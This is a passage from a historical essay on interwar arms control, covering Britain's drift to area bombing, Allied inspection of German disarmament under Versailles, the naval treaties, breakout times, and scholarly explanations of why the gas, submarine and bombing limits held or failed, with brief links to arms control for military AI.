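Britain moved towards attacking whole cities in small steps. When the head of Bomber Command asked to bomb "the middle of Berlin", partly in reply to the raids on London, Newall changed the target to railway communications. The October 1940 directive went further and ordered attacks that would show the enemy the "power and severity" of bombing. A July 1941 directive called for attacks on moonless nights against "congested industrial towns", where the effect on morale would be greatest. The February 1942 directive authorised Bomber Command to act "without restriction". Gray points out that it came before Sir Arthur Harris, the man most often associated with area bombing, took over the command.

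### Vague rules or inaccurate bombs?

One explanation is that nobody could draw a firm line between military and civilian targets. The Hague draft gives this some support. It treated railways used for military purposes as lawful targets, and they ran through the middle of cities. It also treated arms factories as lawful targets but said nothing about their workers' homes. Harris later took this reasoning further when he told the Air Ministry that his orders were to destroy the German economic system, which he said included "workers, houses, and public utilities".

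But the British loosened their limits on bombing knowingly, not because the limits were unclear. In 1938 the Air Council defined military targets narrowly enough to rule out many aircraft factories. The government widened that definition in a written instruction in June 1940, after the war had turned against Britain. The directive of February 1942 made civilian morale the main target, so it did not rely on borderline cases. Vagueness about what counted as a military target was more useful for defending the policy in public. In 1943 ministers still told Parliament that Bomber Command attacked only targets of military importance. Its commander, Arthur Harris, objected to such statements and wrote that the devastation was "produced deliberately".

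The other explanation, that bombers could not hit anything smaller than a city, has better evidence behind it for Britain. The RAF had turned to night bombing, and in the dark most crews could not find their targets. In August 1941 D. M. Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet secretariat, reported on more than 600 photographs that bombers had taken during raids in June and July. Among crews who believed they had attacked their target, these proportions had come within five miles of it:

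| Conditions | Within five miles of the target |
|---|---|
| All raids | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Germany as a whole | 1 in 4 |
| The Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region | 1 in 10 |
| Full moon | 2 in 5 |
| New moon | 1 in 15 |

A circle with a radius of five miles covers nearly 80 square miles, so even crews counted as successful might have missed a whole town. The directive of July 1941 had ordered attacks on cities before Butt's figures appeared, but the figures made it very hard to argue that the RAF could return to precise targets at night.

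Inaccuracy explains much less about Germany, which chose London as a target in September 1940. It also did not force Britain to bomb cities. The Hague draft required aircraft not to bomb if they could not spare civilians, just as the prize rules required a submarine to let a ship go if it could not save the crew. Obeying the draft would have meant giving up most of the night offensive when Britain had few other ways to attack Germany. Sallagar concludes that by then the British could not have stopped bombing indiscriminately without ending the strategic air offensive altogether, and they feared that this would prolong the war and lead to more Allied deaths.

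## Did inspection keep states within the limits, and how fast could they break out?

No inspector checked whether states followed the rules on gas, submarines or bombing, so nobody can tell from them whether inspection would have helped. The limits on numbers and types of weapon allow a comparison, because Allied officers inspected Germany for seven years under the Treaty of Versailles, while the naval powers sent no inspectors to one another's shipyards.

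### The control commissions in Germany

The treaty cut the German army to 100,000 men and the navy to 15,000, and it abolished the air force. Three Allied commissions oversaw the disarmament from 1920. The French general Charles Nollet led the military commission, and British officers led the naval and air commissions. Nollet had 337 officers and about 700 other ranks to cover the whole country. General Morgan, a British member of his commission, thought this was far too few, and Burns and Urquidi agree in their 1968 study.

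The commissions had less power than the word "control" suggests in English. It was used in the sense of the French *contrôle*, which means checking or auditing. The German government had to do the disarming itself. The commissions received lists of its depots and factories, chose where it should hand over weapons and watched it destroy them. They had clear authority only over clauses with a deadline, which were about half of the military terms. The bans on making tanks and poison gas had no deadline, and the treaty did not make clear who should supervise them.

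An inspector who met a refusal could only complain. His commission took the matter first to the German government and then to the Conference of Ambassadors, a committee of Allied diplomats in Paris. If diplomacy failed, the ambassadors could recommend that their governments occupy more German territory. Britain in particular often thought occupation too harsh for the offence, and the Allies became less and less willing to use it.

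The commissions also started late. The treaty took effect nearly seven months after Germany signed it, and in that time the old army demobilised with no inspectors present. Hundreds of thousands of weapons passed into civilian hands, and the Germans said they had already destroyed others. The Allies never obtained reliable figures for what Germany had owned at the armistice, so although they could count the weapons it destroyed, they could not work out how many it had left.

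Deciding what counted as war material was also hard. Morgan asked whether the term covered a field kitchen, or a block of gun steel that had not yet been bored and rifled. General Bingham, who ran the armaments branch, reported that factories made sporting and military rifles on practically the same machines. By 1924 the Allies had inspected nearly 7,000 factories and cleared 6,920 to reopen, but Bingham would not claim that Germany could never turn the factories back to war production.

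Even so, the commissions got most of what the treaty required. By August 1921 Germany had reduced its army to 100,000 men, destroyed the designated weapons and abolished conscription. Most of its offences up to then were missed deadlines, but a few were outright breaches, such as new 77-millimetre guns at the Krupp works in Essen and 57 aircraft that four factories had built or were building without permission.

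The Allies agreed on most of these facts but not on what they meant. David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, believed that the German government was trying to comply in a disordered country, while Alexandre Millerand, the French premier, believed that it was cheating. Whether Germany needed more time or a penalty depended on which of them was right. The inspectors could not settle the question. In June 1920 the three branches of the military commission gave three different accounts of German motives. The Allied leaders met at Boulogne that month and replaced a reference to German "bad faith" with "lack of goodwill".

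The heaviest penalty the Allies used damaged inspection. In January 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr because Germany had fallen behind on reparations, the payments it owed for war damage. Germany refused to cooperate with French or Belgian officers, and inspections almost ceased for nearly two years. When they resumed in September 1924, the military commission made almost 800 visits in six weeks. It found that Germany had revived its General Staff under another name, was training short-term recruits and had left many factories unconverted to civilian use.

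The Allies cited these findings when they postponed their withdrawal from the northern Rhineland, due in January 1925. They left a year later, after the Locarno treaties had improved relations, although Germany had not corrected every breach. When the last commission closed on 31 January 1927, a dispute over fortifications in eastern Germany was still open. The Allies wanted Germany to demolish 88 works and Germany had offered 20, but the next day they agreed on 28. Germany would not accept another inspection team but let individual experts visit, and by the middle of the year they had confirmed the demolitions. The inspections Germany agreed to went more smoothly than much of what the Allies had imposed, though the task was far smaller.

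### What Germany hid

In February 1927, a month after the last inspectors left, General Wilhelm Heye told the German cabinet what the army had hidden. It had about 350,000 rifles, 12,000 machine guns and 675 artillery pieces, with enough ammunition for one day of battle. It had no tanks, pilots or gas weapons.

Burns and Urquidi conclude from research on captured German documents that the commissions detected every significant evasion, although they admit that people who break treaties may not write it down. Their conclusion is generous, because some of the most useful work took place outside Germany, where the inspectors had no authority. In 1922 the German army arranged for the Junkers company to build aircraft in the Soviet Union, and such dealings did not become public until 1926. By 1933 a German flying school at Lipetsk, south of Moscow, had trained about 120 fighter pilots. Krupp set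 up a Dutch company in 1922 to keep its submarine designers at work, and Germany later had prototypes built in Spain and Finland. Some of this may have been legal, because the treaty did not clearly forbid private firms from working abroad.

After 1927 the Allies relied on military attachés, spies and close reading of German documents. The telephone directory of the German army ministry listed a "Generalstab", or general staff, that did not appear in the official army list. French officers found military aircraft for sale in a German company's catalogue. Burns and Urquidi judge that these methods were as effective as the commissions. They also cite the historian Berenice Carroll, who studied German mobilisation plans and found that rearmament did not speed up significantly when the inspectors left.

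Carroll's finding is the study's best evidence on inspection because it compares the same country under the same treaty with and without inspectors. But the case was favourable. Germany in the 1920s had a lively press and a budget that foreigners could study, and the commissions had already spent seven years learning which factories mattered. Its army was also short of money, especially after 1929. Attachés in a closed dictatorship would have had much less information.

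### Two years of warning

In March 1933, two months after Hitler took power, the German army reported that it had enough ammunition for fourteen days of fighting against Poland. Late that year Hitler ordered the army to grow to 300,000 men in 21 divisions. The expansion took more than eighteen months because the army lacked weapons, equipment and trained reserves. Tank and aircraft production also started from very little. Krupp delivered five tanks in August 1933 and another hundred in 1934, and aircraft output rose from 30 a month in 1933 to 425 a month in 1936.

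France and Britain knew much of this at the time. In October 1933 General Gamelin of the French army put German strength at about 140,000 men, which Burns and Urquidi consider quite accurate. The French had sent London a dossier on German rearmament in August, and the British War Office agreed with 90 per cent of it. The Foreign Office nevertheless avoided discussing it for months because Sir John Simon, the foreign secretary, feared that accusing Germany would wreck the disarmament conference. In December he gave the French another reason, saying that British information came from secret sources and could not serve as public proof. The following month the Foreign Office warned that taking the matter to the League would cause "a direct conflict between our two countries". France apparently dropped the idea.

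Simon's second argument points to an advantage of inspectors over spies, which is that governments can publish what inspectors find. But his argument was partly an excuse, since the League had the right to investigate Germany under the Versailles treaty and never used it. In the spring of 1934 the Foreign Office admitted that it had been "inclined to ignore" the breaches while it hoped for a general disarmament treaty.

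French intelligence also drew poor conclusions from good information. In February 1934 Marshal Pétain told his government that Germany had 840,000 trained men. French estimates of that period often counted members of Nazi organisations, most of whom had only weekend training. When German troops entered the Rhineland in March 1936, the French did not realise how much stronger their own forces were.

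Hitler appears to have feared a penalty for openly breaching the limits until Germany regained the Saar, a coal-mining region under League administration. The Saar was to vote in January 1935 on returning to Germany, and an open breach might have led France to occupy it. Germany regained the region on 1 March. Hitler announced on 9 March that Germany had an air force, and a week later he introduced conscription for an army of 36 divisions.

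### Navies without inspectors

Burns and Urquidi found no sign that the naval treaties' negotiators considered using inspectors. If one power broke a treaty and the others found out, they were free to break it too. Naval attachés rarely complained that they knew too little. A battleship took years to build in a large shipyard, so a navy could hardly have hidden an extra one.

Changes to existing ships were harder to judge. A naval gun fires further if its mounting lets the barrel tilt higher, and lawyers disagreed about whether the Washington treaty allowed navies to alter their mountings. According to the New Zealand Times' *United States Navy* (1923), the Americans proposed altering theirs because they believed Britain was doing the same, and withdrew the plan when this proved false in 1922. The US Navy soon tried again, and a press report of April 1923, *Gun Elevations*, describes its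 plan to alter thirteen ships. Charles Evans Hughes, the secretary of state, warned that other countries would follow, but he did not argue that the treaty forbade the changes.

Nobody was legally bound at that point, because the five powers did not exchange ratifications until 17 August 1923 (Foreign Office, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, 1924). In December, with the treaty in force, the United States still intended to spend more than six million dollars on the guns. An inspector could have corrected the mistake about British ships sooner but could not have decided what an unclear clause meant.

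The most damaging suspicions concerned islands that attachés could not visit. Japan had promised not to fortify the Pacific islands it governed for the League, and it let in no naval observers and only a few civilians. American officers came to believe Japan was cheating, and some who had at first scorned inspection gradually came to want it. Burns and Urquidi report that Japanese records did not support the charge, but they think the suspicion helped convince Americans that Japan would break any treaty. Inspectors might have been most useful there for showing that Japan was keeping its promise.

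The London treaty of 1936 gave the parties more information, but nobody had a right to check what the others declared. Each party had to send the others its yearly building programme in confidence. It also had to report details such as tonnage, guns and speed at least four months before laying the keel of a new ship.

### Overweight ships

Burns and Urquidi conclude that the powers appear to have honoured all the naval treaties. They reject the Nuremberg charges that Germany had built battleships above the agreed size and more submarines than its 1935 agreement with Britain allowed.

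Their own volume on Germany casts some doubt on this. It records that Hitler authorised the battleships *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* at 26,000 tons each and that they ended up at 31,000. The declared figures therefore understated the German fleet by 10,000 tons, though the extra weight did not necessarily break a limit, because the 1935 agreement made both ships legal. Other ships did exceed the limits. Italy's *Zara*-class heavy cruisers were each more than 1,000 tons over the Washington maximum of 10,000 tons. Germany told Britain that the *Bismarck* would displace 35,000 tons, the maximum for a battleship, but completed it at nearly 42,000.

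Attachés could count ships and guns but could not weigh a hull, and the best-documented cheating was about weight. The study's favourable conclusion therefore holds much better for the number of ships than for their size. It is also too favourable about the submarine rules, since the Nuremberg judges found that Dönitz had broken them.

The limits on numbers were also fairly easy to keep. The United States stayed below its quotas for years because Congress did not want to pay for more ships. The Washington treaty set no limit on the number of cruisers, so the powers competed in building those. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, finds that the treaties failed to halt naval rivalry. He thinks their breakdown showed that limits are vulnerable when they do not cover every region and every kind of ship. When Japan wanted a larger fleet,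 it could give notice and leave, so it had no need to build extra battleships in secret.

### Inspection and compliance

Burns and Urquidi report that they could not find "any meaningful relationship between supervision and compliance". If anything, states most often broke the treaties with the most elaborate inspection. They attribute this to how the treaties were made rather than to the inspectors, since states violated terms that victors had imposed on them but mostly kept terms they had negotiated. The imposed treaties also had the most inspection because France, its main supporter, had far more influence at Versailles than in the naval talks.

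| Origin of the limits | Inspection | Main examples | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victors imposed them | Extensive | Versailles | Many violations |
| Allies pressed Turkey to accept them | Limited | Lausanne convention on the Turkish Straits, 1923 | No proven violations; the parties revised it in 1936 |
| States negotiated them | None | Naval treaties; Soviet-Finnish treaty of 1920 | Few proven violations in peacetime, apart from overweight ships |
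| States negotiated them | None | Submarine protocol; Geneva Protocol | Some parties broke them in war |
| States negotiated them | Extensive | No example in the study | Unknown |

No freely negotiated treaty had powerful inspectors, so we can't separate the effect of inspection from the effect of imposing terms on a defeated country. Inspection also increases the number of known violations. The naval treaties, for example, might have a worse reputation if inspectors had checked the ships' weight.

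Inspection was not enough to reconcile Germany to terms it resented, and the naval powers did not need inspectors to stop one another from building extra battleships in secret. But nothing in this record suggests that inspection causes cheating, or that it would have been useless in a treaty both sides wanted. Inspection probably achieved a good deal in Germany. Nollet said that by 1923 the Allies had destroyed more war material than Germany had possessed in 1914.

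The study's explanation does not fit the submarine rules. States negotiated the 1936 protocol freely, yet Burns and Urquidi list its violation among the most serious, alongside violations of the imposed treaties. Italy had also freely accepted the Geneva Protocol before it used gas in Ethiopia. Consent seems to have mattered less once a war had begun. The Washington limits expired before the naval powers fought one another, so they were never tested in such a war.

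A larger set of treaties helps only a little in judging whether inspection keeps states within limits. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) used a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala to sort 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their form of oversight: independent verification, self-reporting by states, consultation only, or none. The group with no oversight was the largest, at nearly 40 per cent. The analysis came from a two-day research event and did not measure violations, so it cannot show whether states comply better with inspected treaties.

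Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. They argue that the strongest verification systems arose when rivals had everything to lose from hidden cheating and no other way to discover it. Interwar navies did have another way, because they could count one another's battleships. Germany had no choice about inspection in 1919, so the poor record of inspection under Versailles is weak evidence about inspection that rivals accept for their own protection.

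Wan and colleagues also write that nothing slows the collapse of treaties without enforcement mechanisms. The naval treaties, which had no inspectors or penalties, are a partial exception, because the notice period and the time it took to build a battleship delayed the return to unrestricted competition by several years.

### How long breakout took

The time a state needed to gain from abandoning a limit depended mainly on what it still had to build.

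| Limit | Legal delay | Practical delay | What rivals could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the German army, from 1933 | None; Germany expanded in secret, then renounced the terms in March 1935 | More than 18 months to reach 300,000 men | Recruits, training and arms production |
| Ban on a German air force, from 1933 | None, as above | About three years to raise output from 30 to 425 aircraft a month | Aircraft factories and imports of raw materials |
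| Japanese battleships, Washington treaty | Two years from Japan's notice in December 1934 | Seven years from the notice until the *Yamato* entered service in December 1941 | The notice, and later the building work |
| Ship sizes, London treaty of 1936 | Three months' notice under the general escape clause | Several years to build a larger ship | The notice and the exchanged building data |
| Submarine rules, United States, 1941 | None | Hours to issue the order, though faulty torpedoes limited its effect for nearly two years | Almost nothing before the order |
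| Gas ban, for a state with filled weapons | None | Possibly days, if the weapons were near the front | Movement of stocks and protective equipment |

Japan's departure was the slowest and most public. Japan laid down the *Yamato* in 1937, after the Washington treaty had expired, and kept secret that the ship would displace more than 60,000 tons. In 1938 Britain, France and the United States used the 1936 treaty's provisions to raise their own limit to 45,000 tons, because Japan would not tell them what it was building. They did not know how large the Japanese ships were, but they knew the old limit was no longer safe and had time to change it.

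Warning was of little use to a government that could not act on it. Burns and Urquidi argue that Americans favored naval reduction so strongly in 1935–36 that the Roosevelt administration could not credibly threaten Japan with a race to build warships. They think such a threat might have made Japan reconsider, though Japan's leaders were determined to have an equal fleet and may well have gone ahead anyway.

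Secret preparation could shorten the time a state needed to break out. Germany had been designing and testing submarines abroad for more than a decade when Hitler gave permission in early 1935 to assemble twelve. The first were finished within the year. The preparation had mostly produced drawings, trained designers and a few foreign prototypes, none of which appeared in a count of German submarines.

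A state could break a limit on a type of weapon almost as quickly as a limit on use if its weapons lacked only one part. The Versailles treaty forbade Germany to have anti-tank guns. In his report on 1931, Colonel Marshall-Cornwall, the British military attaché in Berlin, described the army's dummy guns, which had wooden barrels but real steel carriages, shields and sights. If the army had secretly made and stored real barrels, he wrote, it could have armed every unit in a few hours. In 1932, the German navy built fast boats with torpedo tubes, then removed the tubes and stored them for immediate refitting (Burns and Urquidi).

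Rules on the use of AI could have the same weakness. If a weapon system can already find and attack targets, its owner may be able to abandon a rule requiring human approval just by changing the software.

### Detecting preparation and detecting use

A state that builds an extra battleship or raises an extra division breaks a quantity limit long before the new force can fight. That leaves evidence that rivals can find before the damage is done, and gives them months or years to protest or build more weapons of their own. The evidence may be uncertain, as it was with the Japanese islands, and governments may ignore it, as Britain did with Germany.

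Most preparation to break a limit on use is legal. Japan could not have told from the number of American submarines whether their captains would follow the prize rules. The best evidence was in the US Navy's secret war plans.

Movements of gas weapons were easier to observe but hard to interpret. An army that planned to use gas first would bring it forward, and so would an army that only wanted to be able to retaliate, as the Allies did at Bari. Inspectors could have reported the stocks accurately without being able to tell whether they were meant for first use or retaliation.

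A forbidden attack was often easier to detect than a secret factory. Survivors of a torpedoed liner could describe the attack, and doctors in Ethiopia could recognise gas injuries. But this evidence came after people had died, and it could deter further attacks only if someone was able and willing to respond. Rivals who found a battleship under construction still had time to build their own, whereas a country under gas attack needed to have its protection, and any means of retaliating, ready beforehand.

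## Which explanation fits the three cases best?

Neither the ban on gas nor the submarine rules had inspectors, so inspection cannot explain why the gas ban held between the main European enemies while the submarine rules failed. Other possible explanations are the strength of the rules, the advantage of breaking them, fear of retaliation in kind, moral stigma, and the beliefs of the armed services that had to obey. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared several of these explanations across all three cases in studies published in the 1990s.

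### The strength of each rule

If rules restrain governments by their own force, the stronger ones should last longer. Testing this requires measuring a rule's strength separately from whether governments obeyed it, because otherwise the argument is circular. Legro's *Which Norms Matter?* (1997) uses three measures that an observer could have applied before the war. *Specificity* is how clearly a rule defines what it allows and forbids. *Durability* is how long the rule has existed and how well it has survived violations. *Concordance* is how widely governments accept it in their treaties and diplomacy.

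| Rule | Specificity | Durability | Concordance | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Detailed duties towards ships and crews, but no definition of a merchant ship | Based on older sea law; governments restated it in 1930 and 1936 | Every maritime power that fought in the war had accepted it | Germany abandoned it in stages within five months; the United States dropped it on its first day of war |
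| Gas | A short, general ban on use | Italy broke it in 1935–36 and paid little for it | Many parties, but not the United States or Japan, and several had reservations | Held between Germany and its main enemies |
| Bombing | No agreed definition of a lawful target | Two failed attempts at a treaty | Only conditional promises | Britain and Germany abandoned restraint between May and September 1940 |

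Legro ranked the submarine rules as the strongest, the gas ban next and the limits on bombing as the weakest. Strength did not decide how long they lasted. The submarine rules broke down first, and the gas ban outlasted both of the others.

The result depends partly on what counts as specific. Article 22 was more detailed than the Geneva Protocol, but "no gas" was easier to understand and apply. Someone who valued simplicity over detail might have ranked the gas ban first and predicted the outcome better. The three measures also leave out how much a government had to give up to obey, which differed greatly between gas and submarines.

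### What each side stood to gain

On a *balance-of-advantage* account, the wording of a rule matters little, and a government keeps a limit only while it would lose more than it gained by breaking it, given the weapons on both sides and the enemy's likely response.

On that reasoning, Germany should have kept the submarine rules in 1939, since breaking them gained it little. It should also have used gas before mid-1943, while it was better placed than its enemies to attack cities. Britain, too, should have been slow to widen the bombing. On 7 May 1940 Churchill opposed unrestricted bombing because he thought Germany was stronger in the air. Eight days later, after he had become prime minister, his Cabinet authorised raids on German industry.

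Defenders of the account can answer that Germany's attack in the west on 10 May left Britain with less to lose, and that gas would have slowed Germany's own advance. But if such considerations count, a historian can find some advantage behind almost any decision, and the account no longer predicts much.

One version comes from the political scientist George Quester, who suggested that Churchill bombed Berlin in August 1940 to draw German bombers away from the RAF's fighter defences and towards London. Legro finds little direct evidence for this and cites Sallagar's point that the fighter force was not yet in serious trouble on 24 August, though it was two weeks later. Quester's theory may be appealing because the raid turned out to have the effect he describes.

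Legro argued in *Culture and Preferences in the International Cooperation Two-Step* (1996) that scholars should explain why governments want a limit before studying how they bargain over it. His explanation is military culture. The Royal Navy's plans for a war with Japan show why he treats culture as more than a simple response to circumstances. Japan was the navy's main expected opponent until the late 1930s, and it depended heavily on imports by sea. Britain did not have enough battleships to fight Japan in the Pacific and could not afford more. Submarines would have been a cheaper way to blockade Japan, but the navy never seriously considered using them this way (Legro).

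### Accidents and how governments answered them

Armed services spend money, train and gather intelligence for the kind of war they prefer to fight. Legro argues that this also affects how they respond to accidents. If an accident involves a form of attack their service favours, officers tend to treat it as deliberate or as proof that the limit cannot last. If it involves a form they dislike, they tend to doubt the reports, keep them quiet and accept the enemy's explanation.

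His 1994 article compares this theory with three others:

- *Friction*, Clausewitz's term for the confusion of war, makes accidental escalation likelier where operations are complex, fighting is intense and information is poor.
- The *security dilemma* makes it likelier where striking first brings a large advantage, because each side then fears that the other will do so.
- Traditional organisation theory assumes that all armed services want freedom of action and total victory, so it predicts escalation wherever a service has routines for using a weapon.

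In the table, "yes" under a theory means the theory predicts a damaging accident or an escalation. The last column gives the outcome as Legro scores it.

| Case | Friction | Security dilemma | Organisation theory | Military culture | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British submarine sinks another, September 1939 | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| British submarine meets the liner *Bremen*, December 1939 | No | No | Yes | No | No |
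| German submarine sinks the *Athenia*, September 1939 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Britain's response to German bombs on London, August 1940 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Germany's response to British raids, May 1940 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Britain's response to gas incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Germany's response to gas incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Military culture fits all seven outcomes. Organisation theory fits three, and friction and the security dilemma fit two each.

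The German and British navies made different kinds of mistake. A week after a German submarine sank the *Athenia*, the British submarine *Triton* torpedoed another British submarine, the *Oxley*. Each crew had hit the kind of target it had trained to attack. German designers also built their listening equipment to find merchant ships, while British designers built theirs to find other submarines.

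An accident could have happened with the German liner *Bremen* but did not. On 12 December 1939 the British submarine *Salmon* sighted the liner 2,000 yards away. The *Salmon* surfaced and ordered it to stop, as the prize rules required, but a German aircraft appeared and chased the submarine off. The *Bremen* was serving as a troopship, so the *Salmon* could lawfully have torpedoed it without warning.

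The British and German governments responded differently to similar provocations in the air. British bombers hit Mönchengladbach on the night of 11 May 1940, possibly by accident, and returned to the area three nights later. Germany did not retaliate, even after Britain began a deliberate bombing campaign. Hitler reportedly assumed that someone on the British side had panicked under the pressure of the fighting in France. The German air force was also busy supporting the army, as its doctrine required.

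Twelve German bombers strayed over London that August, causing light damage and killing four people. Churchill sent about 100 bombers to Berlin the next day. The London raid was so small that he had good reason to suspect it was a mistake. A month earlier, he had also asked about bombing Berlin, with 1 September as the planning date.

Churchill had long doubted that attacks on civilian morale could win a war. Legro thinks the RAF's advice helped to change Churchill's mind after he became prime minister, because the service had prepared for such a campaign for twenty years and had few other plans. Hugh Trenchard, who led the RAF for much of the 1920s, judged bombing's effect on morale to be twenty times its material effect, and he was known for keeping only officers who agreed with him.

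Neither army wanted gas incidents to escalate. At Anzio in Italy, a German shell hit an Allied depot and released gas, which drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German officer believed him, even though his men would have been in danger if it were a lie. In April 1945 an accident at a German chemical depot contaminated the surrounding twenty kilometres, and again no gas war followed.

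### How much military culture explains

Seven successes out of seven is weaker evidence than it seems. The sinking of the *Oxley* broke no limit, because any warship may attack what it takes for an enemy submarine. The two rows on gas each combine several incidents. All seven cases come from two countries in one war. Legro's version of organisation theory never predicts restraint, so it was bound to fail wherever a government showed it.

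Legro might also be inferring culture from the behaviour it is meant to explain. He partly avoids this by using doctrine, war plans, exercises and official correspondence, much of it from before the war. But a service usually holds more than one set of beliefs, and which set he chooses can determine what his theory predicts. For Germany at sea, he uses the culture of the submarine force, though he acknowledges that the German navy also had a strong battleship tradition. For Britain, he uses the culture of the battleship officers who dominated the Royal Navy.

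Scholars have a similar dispute about the German air force. The historian Williamson Murray argues that it did emphasise strategic bombing. Legro answers that its plans consistently ranked such bombing third, after destroying enemy air power and supporting the army and navy. If Murray is right, Germany's restraint in May 1940 counts against the cultural theory.

The *Salmon*'s patrol report also complicates the argument. The captain wrote that he considered himself bound by international law, and that submarine commanders had received special instructions to follow it rigidly. German captains had similar orders, so orders alone cannot explain why the *Bremen* was spared and the *Athenia* was sunk. Still, the *Salmon*'s captain attributed his decision to the law rather than to the Royal Navy's low opinion of submarine warfare.

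The theory fits less well with decisions outside Legro's seven cases. Legro lists the US Navy with the Royal Navy as a service that neglected submarines, yet the US Navy turned its submarines against merchant ships on its first day of war. The German air force, which he describes as built around the land battle, began mass raids on London in September 1940. British officers disliked gas, but in 1940 their planners were prepared to use it against an invasion. Each time, a government saw a pressing strategic reason to set its services' habits aside. Military culture therefore explains how governments handled minor incidents better than it explains what they did when they thought the war was at stake.

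### Reply in kind and shared expectations

Fear of retaliation in kind explains several of the same outcomes. It fits the restraint over gas between Germany and the Allies, and the use of gas against Ethiopia and China, which could hardly retaliate. It also fits the German submarine campaign, because British surface ships drove much of Germany's merchant shipping from the seas early in the war, so Britain had few German merchant ships to sink in return. Since the cultural theory and fear of retaliation both predict restraint over gas and a German breach of the submarine rules, we cannot tell from these cases which mattered more.

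Bombing is the hard case for this explanation, because the threat of a reply only delayed the raids on cities.

James Morrow, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, has a broader theory of when such threats work. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, starts from the fact that states already at war have no higher authority to punish a breach. A law of war can therefore last only if the parties enforce it themselves. He borrows the idea of an *equilibrium* from game theory, meaning a pattern of behaviour that no party wants to change as long as the others keep to it. An equilibrium requires two things:

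- Obeying must be each side's best response to what the other side is doing.
- Each side must expect the other to obey, and both must understand the limit in the same way.

A public treaty mainly helps create the shared expectation. It states the limit and records who accepts it, which lets each government anticipate what the others will do. But it cannot make obeying the limit worthwhile for a government that gains more by breaking it.

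Morrow's two requirements help to explain why the three rules fared differently. Governments shared a fairly clear understanding of the submarine rules, but Germany and the United States each decided that obeying was not their best course. The promises on bombing lacked even a clear understanding of the limit. The gas ban met both requirements when both sides were well armed with gas, but when one side could not reply in kind, obeying was not the other side's best course.

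A state that cannot reply in kind may also retaliate by other means. Morrow opens with the city of Fukuoka, where an American raid in June 1945 destroyed 22 per cent of the buildings. Japan could not bomb American cities in return, but its Enemy Airmen Act of 1942 made raids on Japan punishable by death. On 15 August, after the emperor had announced the surrender, officers at Fukuoka beheaded seventeen captured airmen. The officers' leader later testified that the Act was meant to prevent raids by frightening American mothers into an anti-war movement. The raids had continued anyway. Japan regarded them as a violation of the laws of war, but its retaliation also violated those laws.

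### Morrow's 48 wars

Morrow also studied violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, a far larger sample than Legro's. According to Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, he found that reciprocity was the key to compliance. A violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Domestic institutions made democracies somewhat more likely to keep obeying a treaty after an enemy had broken it, but Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare".

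Morrow reports three further results in his later book, *Order within anarchy*. When both sides have ratified a treaty, they are more likely to obey it and to respond to each other's violations. Compliance varies with how much room a rule leaves for violations by individuals. Violations also tend to come early in a war.

The result on individuals fits the interwar rules well. One submarine captain or lost bomber crew could break a limit, but governments kept much tighter control of gas. In Morrow's account, the chemical weapons treaties also have a better general record than the rules on prisoners, which have worked in some wars but not others, or the limits on targeting civilians, which have generally failed.

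The finding that violations come early fits the submarine rules best. It does not fit British and American thinking about gas. Britain considered using gas most seriously when it feared invasion in 1940, and the United States did so when it faced heavy losses in 1945.

The effect of joint ratification is harder to see in the three cases. Italy and Ethiopia had both joined the Geneva Protocol, and Britain and Germany had both accepted the submarine rules, yet one party in each pair broke its promise. The United States had not ratified the Protocol but did not use gas. These examples cannot overturn a pattern across 48 wars, but they show that ratification by both sides is neither necessary nor sufficient for restraint. The pattern may partly reflect which governments choose to ratify, since governments that already intend to fight within limits are more likely both to ratify a treaty and to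 obey it.

### Stigma and military usefulness

Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), asks why people came to see gas as a separate and worse kind of weapon. Governments agreed at The Hague in 1899 not to use shells designed to spread asphyxiating gas, before any army had made effective use of them. Price argues that this early ban and the treaties that followed put gas in a category of its own, so leaders who wanted to use it had to justify an exception, which they did not have to do for high explosives. He also finds that governments treated the ban as a mark of conduct between "civilised" nations, which helps explain why they applied it less readily to colonial peoples.

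The Pacific war supports Price's view that cruelty alone did not set gas apart. Legro notes that the Allies accepted burning Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flame-throwers, but some of them considered gas illegitimate for the same task.

But the taboo alone cannot explain why one rule held and another failed. People between the wars also condemned submarine attacks on merchant ships as inhumane, yet the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan in December 1941.

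The military evidence is mixed on a simpler explanation, that governments gave up gas because it was not much use. After British trials in December 1939, officers called gas "a potential weapon of great value", and a review that year predicted that chemical troops would do more in the next war than in the last. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, add that even the threat of gas makes soldiers fight in masks, which limit their vision, breathing and aim. They conclude that far more states would have used chemical weapons if military value were the only consideration.

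The RAF could use explosives instead of gas, and the German army could use tanks, but the United States had no substitute for submarines when it wanted to cut off Japan's imports. Usefulness therefore explains more if we define it as how much a service would lose without the weapon, rather than how much damage the weapon can do.

### Lessons from a longer run of weapons bans

Scharre and Lamberth, analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a research institute, studied limits on weapons from ancient bans on poison to modern landmine treaties. They sorted the reasons why some limits succeeded into two groups.

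The *desirability* of a limit depends on a weapon's military value compared with how horrible it seems, whether because it causes unusual suffering, strikes civilians indiscriminately or threatens political stability. Its *feasibility* depends on four conditions:

- The parties agree clearly on what the rule forbids.
- Their forces are able to comply with it.
- They can see whether others are complying.
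- The rule needs the support of only a few states.

Scharre and Lamberth draw on two earlier lists, by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who both put a weapon's effectiveness at or near the top. For example, nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, but states have been much less willing to give them up. By contrast, governments accepted a ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently partly because they could still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily.

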